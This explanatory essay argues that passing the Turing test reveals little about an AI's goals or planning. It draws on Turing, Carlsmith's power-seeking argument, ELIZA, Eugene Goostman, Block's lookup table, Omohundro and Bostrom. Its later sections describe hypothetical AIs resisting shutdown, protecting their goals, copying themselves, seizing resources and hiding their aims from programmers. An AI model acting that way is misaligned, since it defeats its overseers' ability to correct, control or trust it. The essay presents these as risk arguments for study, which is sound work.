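# Why Passing for Human in Conversation Says Little About an AI's Agency, Goals or Planning

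## The Turing test and what extinction arguments require

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge must say whether a hidden partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and for decades people used it as an informal measure of artificial intelligence. The argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns systems that pursue goals, plan how to reach them and act on the world so effectively that people cannot stop them. A program might hold a convincing conversation without pursuing any goal, and one that plans very well might be unable to write a sentence. Public discussion has often treated conversation and planning as a single milestone, "human-level" AI.

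### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game, because he thought that settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help, but the man can type anything she can, including that the other player is lying. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

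Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces a restricted form of the Turing test to the closing paragraphs of an earlier Turing paper. The test also changes within the 1950 paper. At first the machine replaces a man who is posing as a woman, but some pages later Turing has a man play the other part. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor who spoke at a Royal Society meeting on the paper in October 2025, counted seven different imitation games in it, according to Communications of the ACM.

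Experimenters today mostly leave out the man and woman of Turing's original game and ask the judge to tell human from machine. In the three-party test, which is closer to Turing's paper, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and must pick the human. In the two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Experimenters report a pass rate, the share of conversations in which the judge takes the machine for human. In the three-party test, blind guessing would give a pass rate of 50%, so that rate means judges cannot tell the two apart, and a rate well above it means they find the machine more convincing than the person. The two-party test has no such baseline because a trusting judge may call nearly everybody human, so its pass rate means little unless we know how often the same judges recognise real people.

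Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the three-party game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. This implies a pass rate of at least 30%, so a machine that only just reached it would still lose to the human in most conversations. Turing offered the figure as a conjecture about progress. His standard for doing well in the game was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. He also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Neither prediction concerned what such machines might want or do.

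Turing chose a typed format to keep the test fair. He saw no reason to mark a machine down for lacking human skin, any more than to mark a man down for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses may therefore boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". This rule is sensible for a test of thinking, but it removes most of the evidence about what a machine can bring about in the world.

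### The argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

Versions of the extinction argument differ, and many are loose. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the more explicit ones. His conclusion is an "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction but also a permanent loss of control over the future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether the following will all hold by 2070:

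1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties:
   - advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion;
   - agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world;
   - strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment.
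2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and do great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion in total).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
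6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith gave about 65% to the first premise and about 5% to all six together, which implies a little under 8% for the other five combined if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable, and they are more useful for showing where his doubts lie than as measurements.

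The third and fourth premises concern misaligned goals. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Such objectives are linked to power by instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a capable planner with the wrong objective might work against the people trying to correct it. A harmful system that does not seek power is limited to the power it already has, and people have a better chance of noticing and containing it.

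### Agency, goal-directedness and planning

Three words carry much of the weight in this argument, and everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system steers its behaviour toward an outcome and adapts when the route is blocked. A driver who finds the usual road closed and looks for another is quite goal-directed. A thermostat is only minimally so, because if the boiler fails, it keeps signalling for heat.

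Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences in advance. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person who reasons about the safest way to cut down a tree and then does it. The person has to work out where the trunk will fall before making the first cut, because learning from a mistake afterwards would be too late.

Agency is acting in an environment over time in pursuit of goals. Someone who wants to go to New York buys a ticket, rechecks the departure time and gets up early to pack. These steps are unimpressive individually, but together they show agency because they serve one goal across days. The word also has an engineering sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their behavior.

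These definitions concern what a system does and how its actions depend on what it predicts, not what it experiences. Carlsmith likewise counts a system as a planner if its workings come close enough to modelling consequences and choosing among them that one can predict its behaviour on that basis. He includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of chess, Go or an Atari game and uses it to choose its moves. One can predict that MuZero will defend its king without any view on whether it feels anything. Consciousness may matter a great deal to how people ought to treat an AI system, and Carlsmith says that sophisticated systems might warrant moral concern, but his premises can all be true of a system with no conscious experience.

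MuZero also cannot chat. It would fail the imitation game at the first question, and it plans all the same.

### Which premises a chat test touches

A chat test bears on the first premise, and only on part of it.

Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at certain tasks, and his list includes persuasion and manipulation. A machine that convinces a stranger it is human has done a little of both, but it only has to pass for an ordinary person for a few minutes. The imitation game can even reward weakness, since a machine with perfect arithmetic would do well to hide it. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

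Planning is a harder case because the judge may ask about anything. Another of Turing's sample questions is a chess position with mate in one move, and a determined judge could set longer problems. But the judge sees only text, which may not reveal whether the system is planning. Carlsmith, writing when OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was the leading example, allowed that such a system might do something like planning as it produced its output, but thought the outputs "need not tell us directly". Writing a good business plan on request does not count as agentic planning either, unless the system does it to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith also allows that a system that can only answer questions might be an agent, so the fact that a machine only talks does not prove that it lacks goals.

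Strategic awareness seems easier to test in conversation, but only in part. Carlsmith's rough standard is whether the system's models would let it answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off. A judge could ask that question, and a good answer would be evidence of the system's knowledge, but not of whether it uses that knowledge in making plans. Carlsmith requires both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims, lists among the preconditions that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems. Because a contestant in a Turing test has to deny being an AI, its denials are not evidence of how it represents itself.

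The test provides almost no evidence for the later premises. A machine that talks like a person may be easier to sell, which has some bearing on incentives. But the rules of the game set the machine's aim, the conversation ends after a few minutes, and the machine gains no money, access or control by winning. If it says it wants a holiday, that is part of the role it is playing.

Dillon similarly argued at the Royal Society that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. She also argued that language models make the test irrelevant because they are just sequence predictors. This second argument is weaker, because we can't tell whether a system plans just from knowing that it was trained to predict text, and Carlsmith treats the question as open.

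### Turing on machines taking control

Turing himself spoke of machines gaining the upper hand, but the worry does not seem to have grown out of his test. His best-known remark on it comes from *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture he gave to the '51 Society in Manchester in about that year. More than one typescript survives, so the wording is worth checking. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes the passage from Copeland's edition. Turing suggested that intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. Once the method of machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the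 machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

The conclusion that follows "therefore" rests on machines outstripping human thought, not dying and improving one another. The passage doesn't describe any machine trying to pass for human. The only conversation that matters to the argument is among the machines, and people struggle to follow it, so these machines would do badly in the imitation game unless they simplified what they said for the judge.

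Turing's radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) discusses conversational imitation and the danger from thinking machines separately. Turing's archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates the broadcast to 15 May 1951, on the BBC's Third Programme. Midway through, he repeats his forecast that by the end of the century it will probably be possible to programme a machine whose typed answers are extremely hard to tell from a man's. He compares the set-up to an oral examination, which is nearer to the two-party test than to the 1950 game. The danger comes up much later, in a passage on why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine, he says, could turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" People might still keep the upper hand, perhaps by cutting the electricity when it mattered, but he thought the experience would humble the whole species.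 He likens this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, a comparison that doesn't depend on the ability to converse. Turing expected the imitation within about fifty years, but said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand.

It is uncertain how seriously Turing meant any of this. *Erewhon* is a satire, and the line about anxious intellectuals is plainly a joke. Gonçalves argues that later writers have largely caricatured or played down Turing's irony, which is a reason not to read the lecture as a sober forecast or dismiss it as whimsy. Either way, the reasoning depends on machines having superior intelligence, and Turing, unlike Carlsmith, doesn't explain why a cleverer machine would want control.

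Carlsmith's premises require that account, along with evidence about what real systems can plan and do. Since 1966, some programs have persuaded people that they were talking to a person, or at least to something that understood them, and some of those programs had almost no understanding or ability to plan. Other programs have planned well with little or no conversation. In each case, the question is how much passing for human should, by itself, raise anyone's confidence that the machine has goals, plans ahead or could gain power.

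## ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and the lookup table

ELIZA, created by Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s, is usually considered the first chatbot, a program that converses in text. It is also one of the easiest to recognize as unintelligent, because Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked in *ELIZA*, with the stated aim of dispelling its apparent magic. He expected readers who understood the program to think "I could have written that" and to regard it as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

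### One exchange, step by step

Users typed on a typewriter linked to a shared computer, and ELIZA typed its replies on the same typewriter. Its topics depended on a script, a set of keywords and rules that Weizenbaum kept separate from the program so that it could be swapped for another. The best-known script, DOCTOR, replied roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who tends to turn the patient's remarks into questions. One of Weizenbaum's own example inputs was "It seems that you hate me."

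1. **Keyword.** ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Most words are not in it, but "you" is. Keywords can have ranks, and if a higher-ranking one turns up later in the sentence, ELIZA drops the first and uses that.
2. **Decomposition rule.** Each keyword comes with a list of templates. One template for "you" is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It fits, and it cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
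3. **Reassembly rule.** Each template comes with one or more recipes for a reply. The recipe here is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 means "put the third part here". ELIZA prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.
4. **Fallback line.** If the sentence had contained no keyword, ELIZA would have printed a remark with no content of its own or, under certain conditions, reused something from earlier in the conversation.

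If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template in step 2 would not have matched because the sentence has no "me". ELIZA would then have tried other templates, ending with (0 YOU 0), which comes last because it matches every sentence containing "you".

The word "hate" passes through this process without affecting it, and "admire" or "resemble" would have produced a reply of the same form. Weizenbaum compares the method to a foreigner with a good ear but little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

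ELIZA's most impressive replies can come from its fallback for remarks that contain no keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Twelve remarks later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. "Bullies" contained no keyword, so the program used an earlier sentence containing the word "my", which it had saved for such cases. A reader may well think a therapist has connected the two remarks.

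ELIZA does not plan. It builds each reply from the user's current sentence, and sometimes a stored one, without working out what the user might say next. It does not pursue a goal either. A thermostat compares the room with a set temperature, but ELIZA has no target to compare the conversation with, and its rules would apply in the same way whether the user was feeling better or typing insults.

### What the user supplies

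Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient also credits the psychiatrist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum calls "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

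The ELIZA effect is the human tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because it produces humanlike text. The best-known example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. She knew it was a program, so this was not a Turing test. She treated it as something she could confide in, which requires less of the program than deceiving a suspicious judge.

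According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot. He wanted to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, but he ended up causing that mistake on a large scale. This happened partly by accident. Soon after the 1966 paper, Bernie Cosell wrote an imitation in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, and it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which Weizenbaum's version could not reach. For decades people believed that the original had been written in Lisp. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe finding a printout of an original version in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT and getting it to run on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer he had used.

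The philosopher Ned Block observed that people who set out to explore what ELIZA can do are rarely fooled for long. Its success therefore depends heavily on how suspicious users are and how much they know about machines. Still, in a 2025 experiment, ELIZA passed for human more often than a version of ChatGPT that had no instructions to play a character.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In June 2014 it competed in a Turing test that the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London. The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick*, drawing on a report in The Verge, says that 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations in parallel, some with people and some with programs. A third of the judges took Goostman for a human, and news reports announced that a machine had passed the Turing test.

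A third of 30 is ten people, and if two of them had decided the other way, the figure would have been 27%, below the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. With a sample this small, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprints part of his chat with Eugene Goostman. When he asked whether it read The New Yorker, it said it read so many books that it did not remember which ones. When he said it reminded him of Sarah Palin, it replied that Sarah was a robot, if it was not mistaken, and that "We must destroy the plans of these talking trash cans." Neither reply requires any knowledge of the magazine or the politician.

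Marcus describes Goostman's responses as largely canned, and puerile and evasive by design. He quotes a 2012 postmortem of its performance, which lists the "ploys" that hid its limits: "change the subject if possible", ask questions, steer the conversation and occasionally throw in some humour. By his account, Goostman needed these ploys constantly because it was out of its depth most of the time.

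Eugene Goostman's character made the ploys believable, because a 13-year-old has an excuse for ignorance and silly jokes, and a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for odd English. ELIZA's psychiatrist manner likewise explained replies that would otherwise look like malfunctions. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes similar methods in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held ostensibly as a Turing test. Entrants invented zany characters, got the judges talking about themselves, or printed long prepared speeches to use up the clock. The contest's rules helped them, because interviews usually lasted five minutes and the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply.

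The program steered the conversation towards a goal, but the goal and the planning were its programmers'. They foresaw that a judge would ask about things the program could not discuss, and wrote diversions for those questions. The program only carried out what they had worked out beforehand. If a judge kept returning to the same question, a script could offer another diversion until it had none left, which is a very limited kind of adaptation.

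Goostman's success is much weaker evidence of general intelligence because its programmers built it for this contest. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a world where nobody has heard of the test and somebody builds an AI to track rats across a city. If that system turned out to converse well, this would be strong evidence of general intelligence, since nobody had prepared it to do so. In the real world, nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the first programs to pass will be ones designed to pass. The post acknowledges that this is a matter of degree, and that passing becomes more impressive as the test gets longer.

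Goostman's conversations lasted five minutes, so a defender of the Turing test could fairly reply that a longer test with better judges would have exposed the program. But Ned Block had already described a machine that no judge, however skilled, would expose.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the idea that being intelligent is just being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He described a machine that has this ability but no intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computing and AI research, had sketched the same idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in full.

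In a test that lasts an hour, a typist can produce only so much text, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large, well-funded team that records on tape every one of these conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

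The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour ends. In a simpler version, the programmers write a single reply to each thing the judge might say, which turns the list into a branching tree.

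The machine would pass a one-hour test whatever the judge said, but all it does is match strings of letters. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He supports this with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves into his game against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's skill at chess.

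A judge could ask Block's machine how to move a piano down a spiral staircase and get excellent advice, because a programmer had thought the problem through in advance. The machine itself works nothing out, so even a perfect pass does not show that a machine can plan.

Block's reply to the objection that his lookup table only covers typing matters for the extinction argument. He thinks the senses could also have a finite number of distinguishable inputs, so programmers could in principle store a response to every situation a body might meet. Such a robot would behave just as a person would, anywhere. If the stored responses were those of a ruthless and ambitious person, the robot would acquire money and resist being switched off as cunningly as that person would. Relying on a lookup table would not make it less dangerous to its opponents, and it is harmless only because nobody could build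 it.

### How big the table would have to be

Estimating the table's size for a five-minute chat takes three assumptions. The first is how unpredictable English is. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses a conservative figure of about one bit per character, or five bits per word, which makes each word on average as hard to guess as one drawn from 32 equally likely candidates. The second is that the judge types 100 words in the five minutes, which is slow but realistic for someone who spends part of the time reading. The third is that the table contains one fixed reply for each thing the judge might have typed so far, so the number of entries depends only on the judge's words.

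The judge might then type any of 32<sup>100</sup>, or 2<sup>500</sup>, different things, which is about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so every atom would have to hold more than 10<sup>70</sup> entries. The estimate is low because a judge may also type gibberish, which would need replies in the table too.

Other assumptions also give enormous numbers. Block considered an hour of 100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> sensible possibilities for each, a figure he called utterly arbitrary, and got 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. Shieber assumes speech at 200 words a minute, so five minutes of continuous talk comes to 5,000 bits, or about 10<sup>1505</sup> possibilities. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time and 50 exchanges in an hour, and estimates that the tree has about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes. His inputs give a figure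 closer to 10<sup>18,350</sup>, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

Shieber also calculates how long a conversation the largest possible table could support. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (the Planck length cubed), could support 37 seconds of conversation at the pace of speech. The machine must also fetch its replies in time, and no signal travels faster than light, which cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a more reasonable density, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would support 5.6 seconds.

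Typing is slower than speech, so these limits are more useful in words. The universe-sized store could handle about 120 words, so the 100-word chat would fit, but only at a density nobody can approach. The one-mile store could handle about 19 words. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that a memorizing machine could pass a test of only a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all".

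Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Likewise, a definition of "life" that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody ever made a paper clip. He added, less seriously, that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the machine's tapes could fit inside a volume the size of a human head.

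This seems right as an objection to the definition. But a lookup table would need more storage than the universe can provide, so it is not a serious explanation of what is going on inside a real machine that passes the test.

### What a long test can reveal

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Shieber concedes Block's point that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing can be extremely strong statistical evidence that a machine is not the kind of lookup table Block described. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also argued that the size of the table matters.

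The argument uses an idea from interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks are different, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points and asks Peter which it was. If the networks are different, he can work it out every time. If they are the same network drawn in two ways, the scrambled copy contains no clue and he can only guess. The chance that he guesses right in all of k rounds is 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>, so if he keeps answering correctly, Victoria soon becomes almost certain that the networks differ, without seeing a proof.

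A machine can be said to have a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs. Shieber shows that if a judge picks k inputs at random, a machine without this ability has a probability below e<sup>−k/16</sup> of responding sensibly to more than 75% of them. For 100 inputs this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. A lookup table large enough to provide this ability could not physically exist, so a machine that has it must generate its replies by some process far more compact than a list of them.

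The weakness of Shieber's bound is its assumption that questions are chosen at random. Judges in a five-minute chat tend to ask where the other party lives and what music it likes, and a programmer can prepare for that. Goostman's ploys were useful because judges' questions are this predictable. The bound is much more informative about a long interrogation by someone determined to be unpredictable than about a short chat with an easygoing judge, so pass rates from the two kinds of test don't carry the same weight.

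Block suggested that a program might combine a modest table with some tricks. Real people also misread sentences, get bored and blather, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with "a relatively small number of trees" plus devices like ELIZA's. Goostman was roughly that, and it convinced a third of its judges in five-minute conversations. McDermott doubts that the approach extends to a serious test. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", a program could store the name in one place instead of keeping a separate branch for every possible name, but such savings barely reduce a number such as 10<sup>17,500</sup>. In his view, people see a trivial chatbot do well for a few minutes, imagine that one ten times longer would last ten times as long, and conclude that a trivial program could pass, though nobody has shown that the extrapolation works.

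### Who filled the table

Other critics of Block accept that such a table is possible but ask where it came from. Somebody or something had to work out what Aunt Bertha would say in each of those conversations. Block himself says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers, and he compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because a sensible person is at the other end. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly, in a 2008 essay on giant lookup tables, that whatever filled the table did the thinking.

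McDermott goes further, arguing that we cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, a conclusion Block would reject. If actors imagined every conversation, the table would be a recording of their minds, and the example would prove little about machines. But if cognitive scientists one day wrote a compact program that modeled a human mind, an automatic procedure could, in principle, convert it into a table by computing its replies in advance, much as programmers already speed up software by storing results it will need later. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the program with a limited lifespan, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

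Block and McDermott disagree about what counts as the system. Block counts the device in the room, while McDermott counts the whole table, including the structure it inherits from the program behind it. The disagreement matters less for planning, because both can accept that any working out of consequences happened before the conversation began. Good advice about pianos in the table is evidence of planning somewhere in the table's history, but not that the device will plan when it faces something new.

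*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to *Psychologism and behaviorism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour, without examining its inner workings. For example, the machine could not discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block's answer was that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last 25 years.

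### Tables, scripts and today's language models

The arguments about size also suggest that the language models behind today's chatbots are not lookup tables like Block's machine. A model might have ten trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, each stored in 16 bits. A table of ten-word replies that filled the same storage could cover only about the first eight words the judge typed. A model that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore be computing its replies. It also isn't a script like Goostman's, because nobody wrote its lines in advance, though a prompt may still assign it a character.

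However, a compact process for producing replies need not involve planning. ELIZA does not plan, yet it is far more compact than any lookup table and can reply to sentences Weizenbaum never saw. A chess program that plans by searching many moves ahead is also compact. A language model might hold a good conversation by applying a very large stock of learned patterns one reply at a time, or by working out where the conversation is going and choosing its words to suit. Either method could convince a judge, so a pass rate alone does not show which one the model uses.

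## The paperclip maximizer and optimization power

The best-known early arguments that machines could become dangerous concern programs that play games or run factories, not programs that chat. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), began with a program that played checkers. Later writers used the examples of a chess robot and a machine that makes paperclips. All these machines steer events towards some result, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to measure how well they do this.

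### Wiener's checkers machine and Good's last invention

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes an IBM checkers program. A simple version gives numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and plays the move with the highest total. The learning version also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that correspond best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, Wiener reports, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. It remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same weights at every stage.

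Wiener thought this refuted the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Designers who cannot follow how a machine reaches its decisions may not foresee a harmful one, and a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener advised anyone starting a machine too fast to interrupt to be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

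The bottle factory would stop without resistance if its owner switched it off, and it ruins him only because he finds out too late. Wiener did think that complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, and he compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master. But he did not explain what would lead a machine to dominate its owner.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more interested in how far ahead of us machines might get. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave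 human intelligence far behind. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. It ends by calling the first such machine the last invention anyone would have to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959.

A machine that surpassed people at everything intellectual would presumably talk well too, but Good's argument doesn't depend on this. A machine that could only design machines would set off the same sequence. The argument does require each gain in design ability to be enough to produce the next. If improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them, progress would level off. Good's paper is partly a warning, but its abstract begins by asserting that the survival of man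 depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### A chess robot that resists the off switch

Neither Wiener nor Good explained why a machine with a harmless purpose would work against people, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to. Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He chose chess because Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines, according to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a version of the argument on Omohundro's website.

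Omohundro reasons from what would help the robot achieve its goal, without assuming that it fears death or dislikes people. A robot that is switched off can't win games, so it has a reason to stay on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Copies in many places would make the loss of any one of them less serious, but the robot would still usually protect itself because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

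Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, not because they have a drive to file.

### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom (2012) begins *The Superintelligent Will* by warning against treating machines as people. He writes that people credit very simple systems, such as ELIZA, with a mind. They also expect humanlike motives from any intelligent system, but an artificial mind need not care at all about food, safety, company or reputation.

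Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. An agent could apply great skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom argues that a truly intelligent machine might see that paperclips are not worth the trouble and still not be moved by this. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent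 for long. He says the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal.

Carlsmith's argument uses Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, to link goals to power. Suppose a factory owner gives a very capable planner one final goal, to maximize the number of paperclips.

1. **Staying on.** If the machine predicts that fewer paperclips will exist if it is switched off, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own survival.
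2. **Keeping the goal.** If its makers changed the goal to staplers, its future self would make staplers. Judged by its present goal, that is a loss, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
3. **Gaining means.** Better technology, more materials and greater intelligence would all lead to more paperclips.
4. **Using what people use.** In Yudkowsky's account, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the blog EconLog, the machine doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Leaving you alive has a cost in paperclips.
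5. **Hiding the goal.** People who discovered all this would try to stop the machine. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to persuade its programmers that it is friendly and give no sign of its real aim until it is nearly certain to win.

The list hardly changes if we replace paperclips with grains of sand, which is why Bostrom thought we could predict some of what a superintelligent agent would do without knowing its goal. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out something people need. Bostrom believed an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values.

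In a conversation test, a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to talk like a pleasant, reasonable person, and so would a machine that really was well disposed towards people. A friendly conversation would therefore be about equally probable from either machine. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the ratio is near 1, so the conversation gives us almost no evidence about which machine we are dealing with.

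### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the observation that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. If we know how it ranks the possible outcomes, we can ask how small a target it hit:

optimization power = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as preferred as the one achieved)

The logarithm gives the answer in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size.

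Suppose a school has 1,000,000 possible timetables, and a scheduling program produces the eighth best. Eight timetables, including this one, are at least as good. Dividing 1,000,000 by 8 gives 125,000, and log<sub>2</sub>(125,000) is about 17 bits. Someone drawing timetables at random would need about 125,000 attempts, on average, to do as well. The best timetable would score about 20 bits, and one exactly in the middle of the ranking would score 1 bit.

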